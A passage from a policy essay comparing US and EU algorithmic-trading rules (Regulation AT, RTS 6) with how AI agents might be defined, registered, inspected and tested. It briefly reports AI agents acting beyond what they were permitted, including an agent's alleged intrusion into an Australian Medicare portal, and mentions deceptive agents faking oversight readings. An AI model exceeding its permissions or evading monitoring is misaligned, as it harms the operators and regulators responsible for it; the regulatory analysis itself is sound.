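A bill could define an agent as an AI system that chooses at least one significant detail of an action and can carry out that action outside the conversation. The bill should state that a system stays in scope even if a person approves its actions. It should exclude systems that only give information and those that only carry out details a person has already set. Choosing which agent gets a task should count as a significant detail. The word "significant" is meant to exclude spelling correction and word completion. People would disagree about what it covers, so the regulator would need to publish examples, as ESMA eventually did for trading.

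This definition would cover many harmless agents, including most that draft and send emails. Narrowing it until only dangerous ones remained would repeat the CFTC's mistake with "direct electronic access", a term it used both to describe a technology and to pick out the firms that mattered. FIA said it had failed to define "AT Person" for a similar reason. It believed that order limits should apply to everyone who trades electronically and testing rules to a smaller group, so no single definition could work for both. A law on agents could likewise require every company to name someone responsible for each agent, and apply registration and testing requirements to fewer companies.

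Levels of autonomy could still be useful information in the register. Under the standard tier of Werbach's proposal, as Blycha and colleagues describe it, an agent's record would include its autonomy classification, its function and the data it may access. If a company gave its agent more freedom without updating the record, the entry would be wrong and the company would be accountable for the error, but the law would still cover the agent.

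## Setting the threshold for registration

A law that defines agents broadly needs a further test to pick out the companies that must register. The CFTC realised this late. Its 2015 proposal set no minimum size, and the agency expected it to cover at most 420 AT Persons, about 100 of them new to registration. Several commenters expected thousands, and the hedge funds' association warned of "tens of thousands" if each fund or managed account counted separately.

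### The 20,000-contract line

In its 2016 revision, the CFTC proposed that a firm would become an AT Person only if it traded an average of at least 20,000 contracts a day from January to June or from July to December. The count included every product on the electronic platform of every US futures exchange, and trades for customers as well as for the firm itself. Staff used the exchanges' trading records for the first half of 2016 to estimate that about 120 firms would qualify, including some that were already registered. The agency accepted that it might have missed some firms, because the records sometimes listed a broker instead of the firm behind a trade. FIA also thought 120 was too low, based on what its members had told it.

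According to DSG's *Summary of Industry Comment Letters on CFTC Proposed Regulation Automated Trading* (2016), one small exchange and a brokers' association preferred a threshold based on the value of the contracts traded, while an investment firm suggested either trading volume or the number of messages sent in a given time. The CFTC instead chose completed trades because they set prices and transfer risk, and because firms and the agency could easily count them. Messages are harder to count. In the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading (AT) Roundtable and Comment Period Discussion Points* (2016), staff asked whether other systems sometimes alter or divide a firm's messages on the way to the exchange, which would leave the firm unable to tell how many it had sent.

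The simple count ignored the value of each contract. The CFTC wanted the six-month average to smooth out seasonal peaks, but it also hid short bursts of trading. The mutual fund company whose sale preceded the 2010 Flash Crash set out to sell 75,000 contracts in one afternoon. Spread over the roughly 125 trading days in half a year, this comes to 600 a day, or 3 percent of the threshold, so the company would have stayed outside the rule unless it traded heavily on other days.

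The CFTC asked whether it should average only over the days a firm traded. The fund company would then have been far above the threshold. But so would a business that used an algorithm for one large trade a year, and that business would have had to meet the same testing and record-keeping duties as a full-time trading firm.

### Affiliates, deadlines and exit

A company could try to stay below the threshold by dividing its trading among subsidiaries. The CFTC therefore added together the volumes of all firms under common control, a method it already used for swap dealers. If three affiliates trade 9,000, 8,000 and 5,000 contracts a day, each is well below 20,000, but together they trade 22,000, so the group has to register at least one of them. It must keep registering affiliates until the unregistered ones together trade fewer than 20,000.

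Under the CFTC's draft rule, this group could have complied by registering only its smallest affiliate. The other two, which together trade 17,000 contracts a day, would have stayed off the register, an odd result for a rule aimed at large traders. FIA, by contrast, worried that the group test would require many companies to register even though they did not qualify on their own. In a group of ten affiliates each trading 6,000 contracts a day, seven would have had to register.

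The revision also banned trading through several entities to evade registration. The CFTC gave two examples: a set of shell companies that each stay below the threshold, and a firm that stops trading partway through the year and continues through a new company. Proving that purpose is difficult, so adding up the affiliates' volumes would probably have prevented more evasion than the ban.

A firm that exceeded the threshold had 30 days from the end of the six-month period to register and 90 days to meet the other requirements. In practice, it could have traded above the threshold for much longer before having to comply. If a firm began trading on 1 April at 30,000 contracts a day, its average for January to June would be only about 15,000. It would first exceed the threshold in the period ending on 31 December, and would not have to comply fully until the end of March, a year after it started.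 A firm could give up the duties of an AT Person after two consecutive periods below the threshold, but it stayed registered as a floor trader until it formally withdrew.

### The objections of 2016

At the CFTC's roundtable in June 2016, the trading firms Hudson River Trading, Optiver and KCG argued that even a small volume of trading could endanger a market. KCG had reason to know how quickly software can go wrong, because it was formed by a merger involving Knight Capital. Large trading firms had an interest in making smaller rivals bear the same costs, but the Flash Crash supports their argument, because a seller with a low average volume can place one very large order.

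Hartree, a commodities trader, and AQR, an investment manager, objected that any number would be arbitrary. They were right, since a firm that trades 20,001 contracts a day is no more dangerous than one that trades 19,999. But most laws with a size limit have the same flaw, and a number at least lets a firm know whether the law applies to it. A bigger problem is that a fixed number can become outdated. If trading across the market grew by half, a firm that had averaged 14,000 contracts a day and kept the same market share would exceed the 20,000 threshold. The CFTC planned to change the number only through a formal rulemaking, and Regulation AT never completed that process.

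AQR, Hudson River Trading and others also expected firms to adjust their trading to stay below the threshold. The long averaging period would have made this expensive. A firm averaging 21,000 contracts a day would have had to give up more than 1,000 a day for six months, about 125,000 in all. Some firms near the threshold might have done so, but the largest would have had to give up most of their business to avoid registering.

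A second hedge fund association, AIMA, thought the proposal covered too many firms because it defined algorithmic trading too broadly, and that a threshold would not fix the definition. Better Markets, which supported registration, wanted the threshold to account for trading frequency as well as volume. It also suggested that brokers do the counting, because they already had to know their customers.

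The CFTC responded by dividing the duties into two levels. Every electronic order would go through basic pre-trade controls, and only the largest firms would also have to register, test their software and keep the additional records. This approach works well for errors that a simple limit can catch, such as a mistyped quantity. It is less convincing for the Flash Crash, because the fund company's program sold in pieces sized to the market's recent volume, and each piece could have looked normal.

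A law on AI agents could not easily copy the basic level, because not all of an agent's actions pass through a broker or an exchange.

### The European message test

The EU's definition of high-frequency trading measures activity by messages rather than trades. A firm meets it only if it uses equipment that reduces delays, such as a server housed next to the exchange's, and lets its system handle individual orders without human intervention. It must also send orders, quotes or cancellations at a high rate, averaging at least two messages a second in any one instrument on an exchange, or at least four a second across all the instruments there. Messages count only if they concern instruments with a liquid market and the firm sends them when trading for itself.

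On an exchange that is open for eight and a half hours, two messages a second comes to 61,200 a day, which a firm would reach by sending one new buying price and one new selling price every second. The average also misses bursts, as the CFTC's would have done. A faulty program could send 50,000 messages in a minute, over 800 a second, and still leave the firm below the threshold for the day. The count also covers only one exchange at a time, so a firm could send three messages a second on each of four exchanges without meeting the test, provided that it stayed below two in each instrument.

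Firms that meet the test must keep more detailed records, and they lose an exemption from authorisation that is otherwise open to firms trading only their own money. Yet ESMA found that regulators had not authorised any firm solely because of the test, since such firms already needed authorisation on other grounds. Narrow coverage does not explain the test's failure, because high-frequency trading made up around 60 percent of share trading in 2018 and 2019 on the venues ESMA surveyed.

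A threshold for AI agents could be just as redundant if it mainly applied to companies that other rules already cover. Before choosing a number, a drafter should check which companies above it currently have no supervisor.

About half of those who answered ESMA's consultation on the test were broadly satisfied with it. Many others thought it covered too many firms and wanted to exclude those that trade to offer steady prices to other traders. A couple wanted it to count messages sent for clients too, because a fast system is no less risky when it trades with someone else's money. Some proposed recalibrating the thresholds regularly, while others said firms need fixed ones so they can plan. ESMA left the test unchanged.

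The choice of what to measure can matter as much as where the threshold is set. In *High-frequency trading activity in EU equity markets*, Bouveret, Guillaumie and colleagues (2014) studied trading in 100 shares from nine EU countries in May 2013. High-frequency trading made up 24 percent of the value traded when they counted only firms whose main business it was, and 43 percent when they counted firms that changed or cancelled their orders very quickly. Investment banks accounted for most of the difference. The first method leaves out a bank's fast trading desk, while the second tends to include the bank's slower trading too, so they treated the figures as lower and upper bounds.

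### Measures for AI agents

The CFTC could count contracts because exchanges record every trade. Nobody keeps a comparable record of what AI agents do, so a measure for agents is useful only if someone other than the company can check it. The table compares five candidate measures.

| Measure | Who can observe it | How a company could evade it | Harms it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer; the data centre can estimate it | Train a smaller model on a larger one's answers | Careless use by a company that rents the model |
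| Number of users | The provider | Sell one agent under several brands | Damage by internal agents that have no outside users |
| Actions per day | The operator; each website sees only its own share | Pack many steps into one script | A single destructive action |
| Money moved | Banks and payment companies | Split payments among accounts | Leaks, break-ins and deleted data |
| Permissions held | The operator and the services that grant access | Divide permissions among agents that work together | Access that an agent gains without permission |

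Training compute is the number of calculations that a developer uses to train a model. The EU's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer knows the figure before it releases the model, so a compute threshold can cover internal models such as the one that entered the Australian Medicare portal. But training compute doesn't measure what an agent is doing, so the figure would be the same for a hospital and a recipe website that rent the same model. A fixed threshold also becomes less useful as developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer calculations.

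The number of users seems a natural measure for consumer products. Warner's AI AGENT Act uses it to decide which platforms are covered, though not which agent providers. For other agents, it is often unclear who counts as a user. A shop's refund agent might have nine users if only the staff who supervise it count, or a million if every customer does.

Actions per day come closest to the CFTC's measure, but actions, unlike futures contracts, are not standard units. If an agent runs one script that deletes 10,000 files, the company will want to count one action and the regulator may want to count 10,000. The money an agent moves is easier to count, and banks keep their own records of it, which would make false reports risky. A threshold based on money would suit payment errors and fraud, but the agent in the Medicare case moved no money.

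A rule based on permissions would not need a numerical threshold. A law could list the permissions that matter, such as making payments without a person's approval, deleting other people's records, running commands on a server or starting other agents, and require a company to register if its agent held any of them. An inspector could check the agent's settings on any day, without waiting for a six-month average. Companies would also have a reason to remove permissions their agents do not need, and avoiding registration this way would be welcome because it makes the agents safer. The main weakness is that an agent may find a way to do things that nobody has allowed, as OpenAI's agent did at Hugging Face.

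Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose measuring an agent's "agency" directly. They break it down into how rigidly the agent keeps to its preferences, how far it works without asking people, and how persistently it pursues a goal despite obstacles. They would estimate each from the model's internal activity, using simple statistical tools called probes. Regulators could then set limits for each industry and an overall ceiling. Boddy and Joseph argue that a deceptive agent would find it harder to fake these readings than its answers.

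This might help with agents that look for ways around a block, but the proposal still needs testing, and only someone with access to the model's internal workings could take the readings. Boddy and Joseph also want operators to be able to turn each trait up or down, so a company could turn the traits down for an inspection and back up afterwards. Nor would a low score make an agent harmless, since Knight Capital's router did enormous damage even though it had no goals and never adapted.

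### Four companies compared

The companies and figures here are illustrative. Suppose lawmakers are considering five thresholds: 10<sup>25</sup> operations of training compute, 1 million users, 1 million actions a day, $10 million moved a day, or any permission on a list of sensitive ones. The first three companies rent their models, and the fourth is testing an unreleased model of its own.

| Company | Own training compute | Outside users | Actions a day | Money moved a day | Sensitive permissions |
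|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe app | None | 3 million | 2 million | $0 | None |
| IT contractor for clinics | None | 50 | 4,000 | $0 | Deleting patient records |
| Payroll company | None | 800 | 20,000 | $30 million | Paying without approval |
| AI developer | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | 0 | 500,000 | $0 | None outside the test environment |

The thresholds for users and actions would each cover only the recipe app, whose agent can do little more harm than adding the wrong ingredient to a shopping list. Both would miss the IT contractor, whose agent takes only 0.4 percent of the actions needed to meet the threshold but could erase records at 50 clinics with one mistaken command. The money threshold would cover only the payroll company.

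A law that combined permissions with training compute would cover the contractor, the payroll company and the AI developer, and leave out the recipe app. It would use permissions to identify companies that have given an agent the power to do serious harm, and compute to identify developers whose models may be able to get past their restrictions. The law could still use volume to decide how often a registered company must report, since choosing the wrong number would then matter less.

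The combination would not solve every problem. Many companies give their agents broad permissions out of convenience, so unless the list were short, the register could grow as large as the one commenters feared in 2016. A developer could also stay just below the compute threshold and improve its model in other ways, such as letting it spend longer on each task.

Adding up the activity of affiliates would also work less well for agents than it does in trading. Suppose 1,000 independent shops each use the same refund agent, which takes 2,000 actions a day in each shop. That makes 2 million actions a day, but the CFTC's method would count each shop separately because they have different owners. A fault in the agent could still affect all of them on the same day. If a law used a volume threshold, it should also count the actions of all copies of an agent together and require the supplier to report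 the total.

The CFTC's timetable, which might have given a growing trading firm a year to register, would be far too slow for agents. A new agent could spread to thousands of businesses in much less time. A threshold based on permissions avoids the delay because the law can require a company to register before it gives an agent any of the listed permissions.

The CFTC tested its threshold against six months of trading records before proposing it. A legislature that set the threshold for AI agents at 1 million actions a day would not know whether it was covering a dozen companies or 10,000. The legislature could first require a sample of companies to report their agents' permissions and activity for six months, then let the regulator set any numbers and decide the list of permissions.

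## Deciding what the regulator may inspect

A law that requires registration must also say which of the registrants' records the regulator may see, and on what terms. For Regulation AT, the argument over access was mostly about source code, the written instructions that make up a program. Several of the proposal's critics accepted that trading firms should have to keep their code, but objected to how easily officials could have read it.

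### The terms the CFTC proposed

The CFTC's 2015 proposal would have put each firm's code repository under Rule 1.31, its general record-keeping rule. That rule required firms to keep records for five years and produce them, at their own expense, for any CFTC representative. In a statement printed with the proposal, Giancarlo complained that the Justice Department could also inspect the code at any time and for any reason, and asked why prosecutors should get it without a subpoena.

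Many firms considered their code their most valuable secret. FIA's *Protect source code to protect innovation in markets* (2016) describes it as "a codified business plan", because it shows how a firm will trade in future as well as how it traded in the past. FIA pointed out that food inspectors check a factory's hygiene and take samples, but do not get the secret recipe. The comparison is fair for routine visits, but after an outbreak of food poisoning an inspector may need to know exactly what went into the food. The CFTC said it wanted code for similar occasions, such as market disruptions, but FIA was right that the 2015 text did not limit inspections to them.

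Firms also doubted that the government could keep their code safe. Hackers had recently stolen 21.5 million personnel records, including Giancarlo's, from the federal Office of Personnel Management. In *CFTC Rule Gives Regulators End-Run Around Fourth Amendment*, an article from the libertarian Cato Institute, Knight (2016) pointed out that an outside consultant would also have had access to the code, because Rule 1.31 required firms that stored their records electronically to hire one who could download them.

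The CFTC replied in its 2016 revision that commenters had misunderstood the proposal. It had never meant to collect code routinely or hold it in a central store. The revised text took source code out of Rule 1.31 and required firms to keep three kinds of record for five years:

- the code itself, including settings and configuration files
- records of material changes to the code
- log files showing what the trading system did

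Firms had to keep change records and logs only if they already produced them in the ordinary course of business.

The CFTC could have obtained any of these records by subpoena or special call. Its market oversight staff had used special calls for years, on their own authority, to ask traders for information. But the commissioners would have had to approve a special call for source code and the related records.

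| | 2015 text | Special call, 2016 text | Subpoena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Any CFTC or Justice Department representative | The commissioners, by vote | The commissioners, by vote |
| Typical use | Not limited | Market oversight, for example after a disruption | Investigating possible violations |
| What the agency must show | Nothing stated | Nothing stated | That the material is "reasonably relevant" to an inquiry within its powers |
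| Can the firm go to court before handing over its code? | No procedure for it | No procedure for it | Yes |

In his dissent from the revision, Giancarlo objected mainly that firms would lose the chance to go to court, where the owner of subpoenaed code can contest the scope, timing and manner of a demand. The owner has no say in a vote inside the agency. He added that the special call would not be faster, because both routes required a vote. The rule also did not stop oversight staff from passing code to enforcement staff, who would otherwise have needed a subpoena.

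The CFTC answered that its oversight staff might need to understand a disruption even when nobody suspected a crime. This was reasonable in principle, but the oversight staff had never asked for source code, according to Risk Desk (2016), a trade publication that covered the commissioners' November meeting.

The two sides were closer on security. The CFTC suggested that its staff could read code at the firm's offices or on a computer with no network connection. Giancarlo asked for much the same, and also wanted the agency to return the code afterwards. But the CFTC put its precautions in the explanatory preamble rather than the rule itself, so a later Commission could have ignored them. The agency would have given up very little by writing them into the rule, and it would have removed one of Giancarlo's better arguments.

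### The constitutional argument

The CFTC based its claim on the Commodity Exchange Act. Several sections of the Act require registrants to keep books and records and to open them to any representative of the agency. Another section lets the CFTC make rules reasonably necessary to carry out the Act. Registration would therefore have brought a firm under these inspection powers, which is partly why firms cared so much about it.

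Opponents replied that code was not a record in this sense. Giancarlo (2016), in *Opening Statement of Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo before the CFTC Staff Roundtable*, contrasted records of past trading with instructions for future strategy. Mondaq's *Energy Metro Desk Editor Argues the Necessity of Proposed Reg. AT* reports that John Sodergreen, a trade editor, took the opposite view and called code a record of a firm's "intent to trade". Massad, the CFTC's chairman, pointed out that the agency's staff already reviewed confidential information about the future, including trading strategies and companies' commitments to buy commodities. That was a good answer to the claim that regulators see only the past. But leaked code could do more harm than a leaked purchase commitment, which gives away one transaction, because a rival could use the code to copy an entire business.

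The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches. In a statement printed with the CFTC's withdrawal notice in 2020, Quintenz called the plan to obtain code without a subpoena "likely unconstitutional", but did not explain why. The best support for this view is *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), which the Supreme Court decided five months before the CFTC's commissioners approved the first proposal. Los Angeles required hotels to keep guest records and show them to any police officer on demand. The Court struck the requirement down because hotel owners could not have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced a penalty. A vote of the CFTC's commissioners would probably not count as neutral review, since they run the agency that wants the code.

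The Court applies a looser standard to "closely regulated" industries. Justia's legal reference guide *Searches and Inspections in Noncriminal Cases* says the Court called this exception narrow and had recognised only four such industries in 45 years: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards. The CFTC could have argued that futures trading also qualified, because brokers had long had to open their books to inspectors. That argument would have been weaker for firms that traded only their own money and had never registered.

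An AI regulator would face the same question with even less history to rely on. In *Donovan v. Dewey*, a 1981 case about mine inspections, the Supreme Court said that an industry did not need a long history of regulation to count as closely regulated, because otherwise a new industry such as nuclear power could never qualify. Supporters of AI inspections could cite the case, but they could not be confident of winning, because the boundary is unclear even for ordinary businesses. The Tenth Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, sent a Kansas kennel owner's challenge to surprise inspections back to the trial court, which had to decide whether the kennel was closely regulated.

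No court ruled on the source-code clause, because the CFTC withdrew it first. Quintenz's "likely" was probably too strong for brokers and advisers who had been registered for decades. It was more plausible for firms that would have been new to registration. A law on AI agents could avoid most of the risk by giving a company a few days to raise objections with an independent official before it must hand anything over. In *Patel*, the Court accepted that police who feared tampering could guard a hotel's records until a hearing. An AI regulator could similarly order a company to preserve its records immediately, leaving any dispute about access for later.

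Several critics of Regulation AT suggested a similar compromise. Markets Media's *The CFTC (Still) Wants Your Intellectual Property*, written by the law firm Crow & Cushing, proposed that firms keep every version of their code and that the CFTC obtain it by subpoena. MFA, the hedge funds' association, and Knight also accepted a duty to preserve code. Knight pointed out that US authorities took about five years to arrest Sarao after the Flash Crash. A few more days for legal process would hardly have mattered. This compromise would not have satisfied Better Markets, which wanted regulators to have code in real time to detect manipulation. But the CFTC had no staff ready to read millions of lines of code during a crash, and Giancarlo doubted that anyone could usefully do so.

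### What source code can explain

Firms also told the CFTC that it would learn little from their code alone. According to the CFTC's account of its 2016 roundtable, the trading firm KCG said that after a problem it would first check its log files to see whether faulty data had come in or a control had misfired, and might then have a developer go through the code. Another firm, Optiver, said logs help show whether an order came from a person, market data, a changed setting or the code itself.

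The major trading failures mostly support the firms' argument that their code is of limited value to regulators, though the firms had an obvious interest in making it. Reading Knight Capital's new software would not have revealed the old code left on one server. In the Citigroup case, records of the trader's inputs and dismissed warnings explained far more than the algorithm's code could.

Code is more useful as evidence of intent. A program written to place large orders and cancel them before anyone can accept them is good evidence that the firm meant to mislead other traders. Better Markets made this argument in its comments to the CFTC and considered the source-code clause the most important part of the proposal. It warned that investigators could not reconstruct a manipulative algorithm from market data alone.

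The CFTC largely accepted the industry's point when it added logs to the list in 2016. But it did not require firms to keep logs, so a firm that logged nothing would not have broken that part of the rule. This gap mattered less in futures markets because CME and ICE already required many traders with direct connections to keep detailed electronic records of their orders for five years. AI agents have no exchange to set such rules, so a law would have to specify what their logs contain.

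### Information requests in the EU

MiFID II relies mainly on a firm's description of its trading, rather than on its code. The firm must give this description to its home regulator on request, and the regulator can then ask for more information. RTS 6 also requires firms to record material changes to their software, including who made and who approved each one. Firms that meet the test for high-frequency trading must keep accurate, time-ordered records of all their orders, cancellations, trades and quotes for five years and show them to the regulator on request.

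Supervisors can read a description much faster than code, and a firm reveals less by supplying one. But the firm writes the description, so it may contain the firm's mistakes. Knight Capital's managers could have described their router honestly without knowing that one of its eight servers was still running old code. Time-ordered records let a regulator check the description against what the system actually did.

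MiFID II also gives EU regulators a general power to obtain any document or data they consider relevant to their supervision, which could include code. This power has caused much less controversy than the CFTC's proposal, probably because the law does not single out source code and regulators usually begin with less sensitive records.

### Ranking the records of an AI agent

The table lists five kinds of record that an AI agent leaves, starting with the one most likely to help an investigator after an incident.

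| Record | Contents | Use to an investigator | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action log | What the agent received, what it did and what came back, with times | Very high | High, because it may contain customers' private information |
| Tool permissions | The systems the agent could use and what it could do in them | High | Medium, because attackers could use it as a guide |
| System prompt | The company's standing instructions to the agent | High | Medium, because it may reveal business methods |
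| Test results | How the agent behaved in trials | Medium | Medium to high, because they may reveal faults that nobody has fixed |
| Model weights | The numbers that a model acquires in training | Low | Very high, because anyone with a copy can run the model |

What a supervisor inspects first would depend on the purpose of the inspection. On a routine visit, it might start with permissions and test results, because nothing has gone wrong yet and the logs would be enormous. After an incident, it might start with the log, which is usually the only record of what the agent did. The dispute over whether OpenAI's agent hacked the Australian Medicare portal was largely about what the agent had sent to the server, which a complete log would show.

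Logs are also the records most likely to harm people outside the company if they leak. A refund agent's log contains names and addresses, and the log of an agent that helps patients or legal clients could contain far more sensitive information. A regulator should therefore ask only for the entries from the relevant hours. It could also let the company remove names that do not matter to the investigation.

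Model weights are even less useful than source code for explaining a particular action. A programmer can point to the line of a trading program that makes it sell when the price falls below a set level. A large model has billions of weights, and no single one holds a rule such as "refund only returned goods". The same weights may run both a shop's refund agent and a hospital's assistant. An agent's actions also depend on its instructions, the messages it receives, the results its tools return and, often, some randomness in how the model generates text.

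An investigator needs the log as well as the weights, because the log records the inputs the model received. The investigator could then give the model the same inputs many times and see how often it repeats the mistake. Researchers can also learn something about why a model gave an answer by studying its internal activity, but studying a particular incident this way still requires the original input.

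The company can run these tests on its own computers while the investigator watches, so the regulator does not need a copy of the weights. Developers often replace models within months, so the law should require a company to preserve the version involved in a serious incident until the investigation ends.

Companies that rent their models from developers could not produce the weights. The CFTC's 2016 revision would have made trading firms responsible for producing code that belonged to their software suppliers, and Giancarlo objected that the firms had no control over it. A law on agents should direct each demand to whoever holds the record. A retailer that rents its model would supply its instructions and logs, and the developer would preserve the model and make it available for testing.

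### What regulators can already obtain

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission the widest powers of this kind. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, which developers can adapt to many tasks. It can demand a developer's technical documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. If that is not enough, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

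These powers would be of limited use after many incidents involving agents, because they apply to the companies that provide models. The Commission could use them to question the developer of a retailer's model, but not to demand the retailer's own logs. The Act also excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. A developer could argue that this exclusion covers an internal agent like the one in the Medicare case.

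For high-risk AI systems, the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024 gives national authorities access to documentation and to the data used in training and testing. They can demand source code only if they need it to check compliance and have found the documents and tests insufficient. Leaving source code until last is sensible, and the CFTC's Regulation AT might have met less resistance if it had done the same. The Act also requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, which were due to apply from August 2026.

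Companies have to keep the logs for at least six months, a tenth of the five years the CFTC proposed. Six months is probably too short. OpenAI took nearly half that time, 83 days, to report the Medicare breach. In the Sarao case, logs kept for six months would have been gone years before the arrest. Keeping every log for five years would be expensive and bad for privacy, so a law could require a year or two for ordinary logs and longer for any that relate to a reported incident.

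In the United States, regulators rely more on general powers of investigation. The FTC can issue civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas, and the recipient can ask the agency to narrow or withdraw them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law does not give the state a general right to inspect their logs or models, so officials depend heavily on the developer's account.

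### One night of false refunds

The retailer with 40 agents shows how an investigator might use these records. Suppose that between one and four in the morning, its French refund agent makes 1,800 payments averaging €45, a total of €81,000, to customers who returned nothing. There are at least five possible explanations:

- A thief used the agent's password.
- The warehouse database wrongly listed the goods as returned.
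- Customers sent messages designed to trick the agent.
- An employee changed the agent's instructions.
- The supplier changed the model.

The investigator first compares the bank's records with the agent's log. Every payment matches an action in the log, so the agent made the payments and the investigator can rule out the thief. The log also shows that the agent checked the warehouse database each time, got the correct answer, "no return recorded", and paid anyway. The customers' messages are ordinary requests with nothing hidden in them.

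That leaves the instructions and the model. The retailer's other 11 refund agents use the same model and made no false payments that night, so the instructions are the more likely cause. Their change history shows that an employee published a new French translation at 12:40. The original told the agent to refuse a refund if the warehouse had no record of a return, but the translation told it to approve one.

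To confirm this, the investigator asks the retailer to rerun 100 of the night's requests in a test environment with both versions of the instructions. The agent refuses all 100 with the old version and approves 97 with the new one. The loss grew so large because the agent's permissions let it pay up to €200 at a time without approval and set no limit on the total for the night.

The investigator found the cause without seeing the weights, but could not have done so if the log had listed only payments. Such a log would not have shown whether the agent's mistake came from the database, the customers or the instructions. A law should therefore require logs to include what the agent received as well as what it did, along with the versions of its model and instructions. The CFTC's 2016 text required firms to keep records in a way that ensured their "authenticity and reliability". For an AI agent,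 this should mean at least that it has no permission to edit or delete its own log.

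## Requiring tests before release and after changes

In the refund example, the investigator found the fault by running 100 of the night's requests through both the old and new instructions. If the retailer had run the same test before publishing the translation, it would have seen 97 wrong approvals without losing any money. Since 2018, EU law has required trading firms to test their algorithms before using them, and Regulation AT would have required the same in the United States.

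### The sequence in RTS 6

The EU's testing rules are in RTS 6, officially the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017). Before a firm uses or substantially updates an algorithm, it must settle how it will develop and test it. The tests have to show that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, and that it keeps working when markets are under stress. The main steps are:

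1. **Conformance test.** The firm checks that the algorithm works with the exchange's matching engine and reads the exchange's data correctly. It must repeat the test if the exchange makes a material change to its own systems.
2. **Behaviour tests.** The firm tests the algorithm in an environment separate from live trading, which can be its own or one that an exchange or software vendor provides.
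3. **Sign-off.** A person chosen by senior management authorises the release.
4. **Limited deployment.** The firm sets limits in advance on the number of instruments and exchanges, the price, value and number of orders, and the size of the positions the algorithm can build up.
5. **Yearly self-assessment.** Risk managers review the firm's algorithms and controls and write a report. Internal auditors check it, senior managers approve it, and the firm must fix any deficiencies.

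When the European Commission adopted RTS 6 in 2016, it said that the limits should be "cautious" and that firms should watch a newly deployed algorithm more closely, even if it had already worked well on another exchange. RTS 6 does not specify how long the limits should last or what would justify raising them.

The steps catch different faults. A separate test environment might not have revealed Knight Capital's problem, because the new software could have worked perfectly there while the old code remained on one live server. A limit on the number of orders would have stopped that server early, whatever the cause.

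### The stress-test rule

As part of the yearly self-assessment, a firm must test its systems with twice the highest number of messages it sent and received in the previous six months, and with twice its highest trading volume. The tests also cover its controls, including the function that cancels all its orders in an emergency.

RTS 6 does not specify whether to count messages by the day or by the second, and the choice can greatly change how demanding the test is. If a firm's busiest day brought 8 million messages over eight and a half hours, doubling that gives 16 million, or about 520 a second on average. But if the same firm's busiest second brought 5,000 messages, doubling that gives 10,000 a second, about 19 times as many. In ESMA's 2021 review, a few firms asked for guidance on this kind of detail.

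Other firms objected to the six-month window and cited the turmoil of early 2020 as a reason to let them choose realistic scenarios. In the example, if a crisis brought 20 million messages in a day, the firm would have evidence only that its systems could handle 16 million. Its next test would have to reach 40 million if run within six months of the crisis, but after that the crisis would drop out of the window and the target could fall back to 16 million. Growth causes a similar problem. A firm whose peak rises by 10 percent a month will exceed double its old peak after eight months, before the next yearly test is due.

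In its 2026 briefing, ESMA accepted that simulating a high volume of messages is fairly easy, but simulating the whole path of a trade, from generating the order to processing the completed transaction, is harder. For the full path, it asks firms for "a reasonable level of assurance". The test measures only capacity, so a system that passes can still send the wrong orders.

### Regulation AT's testing standards

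The CFTC's 2015 proposal was broadly similar. It would have required firms to keep development separate from live trading and to test their code, and any changes to it, before use. Firms would also have had to regularly run their algorithms against historical market data and stress test them under a variety of conditions. Exchanges would have had to provide test environments.

RTS 6 is more specific than the CFTC's standards about who authorises a release and how to limit its first use, and unlike them it sets a number for the stress test. FIA nevertheless objected that the CFTC's standards would force firms into fixed procedures. European firms have worked under RTS 6 since 2018, which weakens the claim that such rules are unworkable, though not the complaint about their cost.

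The CFTC's 2016 revision would have let firms rely on certificates from their software suppliers, mainly to meet the development and testing standards. This was practical for firms that could not inspect the software they bought, but a supplier can only certify the tests it has run. Under RTS 6, the firm keeps full responsibility for testing, even when it uses someone else's test environment.

### Complaints from firms and exchanges

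Most respondents to ESMA's consultation thought the testing rules had achieved their aims, but most also wanted better test environments. Some said the environments exchanges offered were suitable only for checking connections, testing simple algorithms and running some stress tests. A large group wanted more realistic conditions, such as better data, the same message capacity as the live market, and other orders to trade against.

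One respondent wanted exchanges to let firms' algorithms interact with one another during tests, rather than only replaying old data. Replays have a serious weakness, because the recorded prices do not react to the orders of the program being tested. The programs in the 2010 Flash Crash did their damage by reacting to one another, so a replay could have shown each of them working normally.

Other complaints were that test facilities were not open often enough, which delayed releases, and that some exchanges charged for them. Criteria also differed between exchanges. Some firms had to build special versions of their software just for the certification test, so they were certifying a program they would never use. One suggestion was to have a dedicated team run the tests, because a developer who has misunderstood a requirement will probably test the code against the same misunderstanding.

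Exchanges and trading firms also disagreed about who should do the testing. Exchanges said that only the firm could judge whether its algorithm was sound. Firms replied that realistic tests depended on the exchanges, which were best placed to simulate their own markets. Most respondents who saw an overlap between the duties of exchanges and firms thought it was useful. But a number of firms seemed not to know that they must explain to the exchange what testing they have done, a requirement found in a separate regulation written for exchanges. A law on AI agents should put each duty in the text that the company responsible for it will read.

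ESMA dropped its plans to define "disorderly trading conditions" and to give firms a template for the self-assessment. It proposed to rewrite the testing rules around outcomes, such as not adding to excess volatility, and to leave the method to each firm. Some firms had asked ESMA to relax the separation between testing and live trading, but it refused. It also proposed that firms do the self-assessment every two years instead of every year, and that they be newly required to send it to the regulator. The 2026 briefing still describes the assessment as annual.

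Requiring firms to submit their reviews to the regulator is probably more useful than setting a yearly deadline for them. A regulator that read Citigroup's reviews before the 2022 crash might also have overlooked the missing limit on baskets, but it could have compared the reviews with those of other firms.

### What counts as a material change

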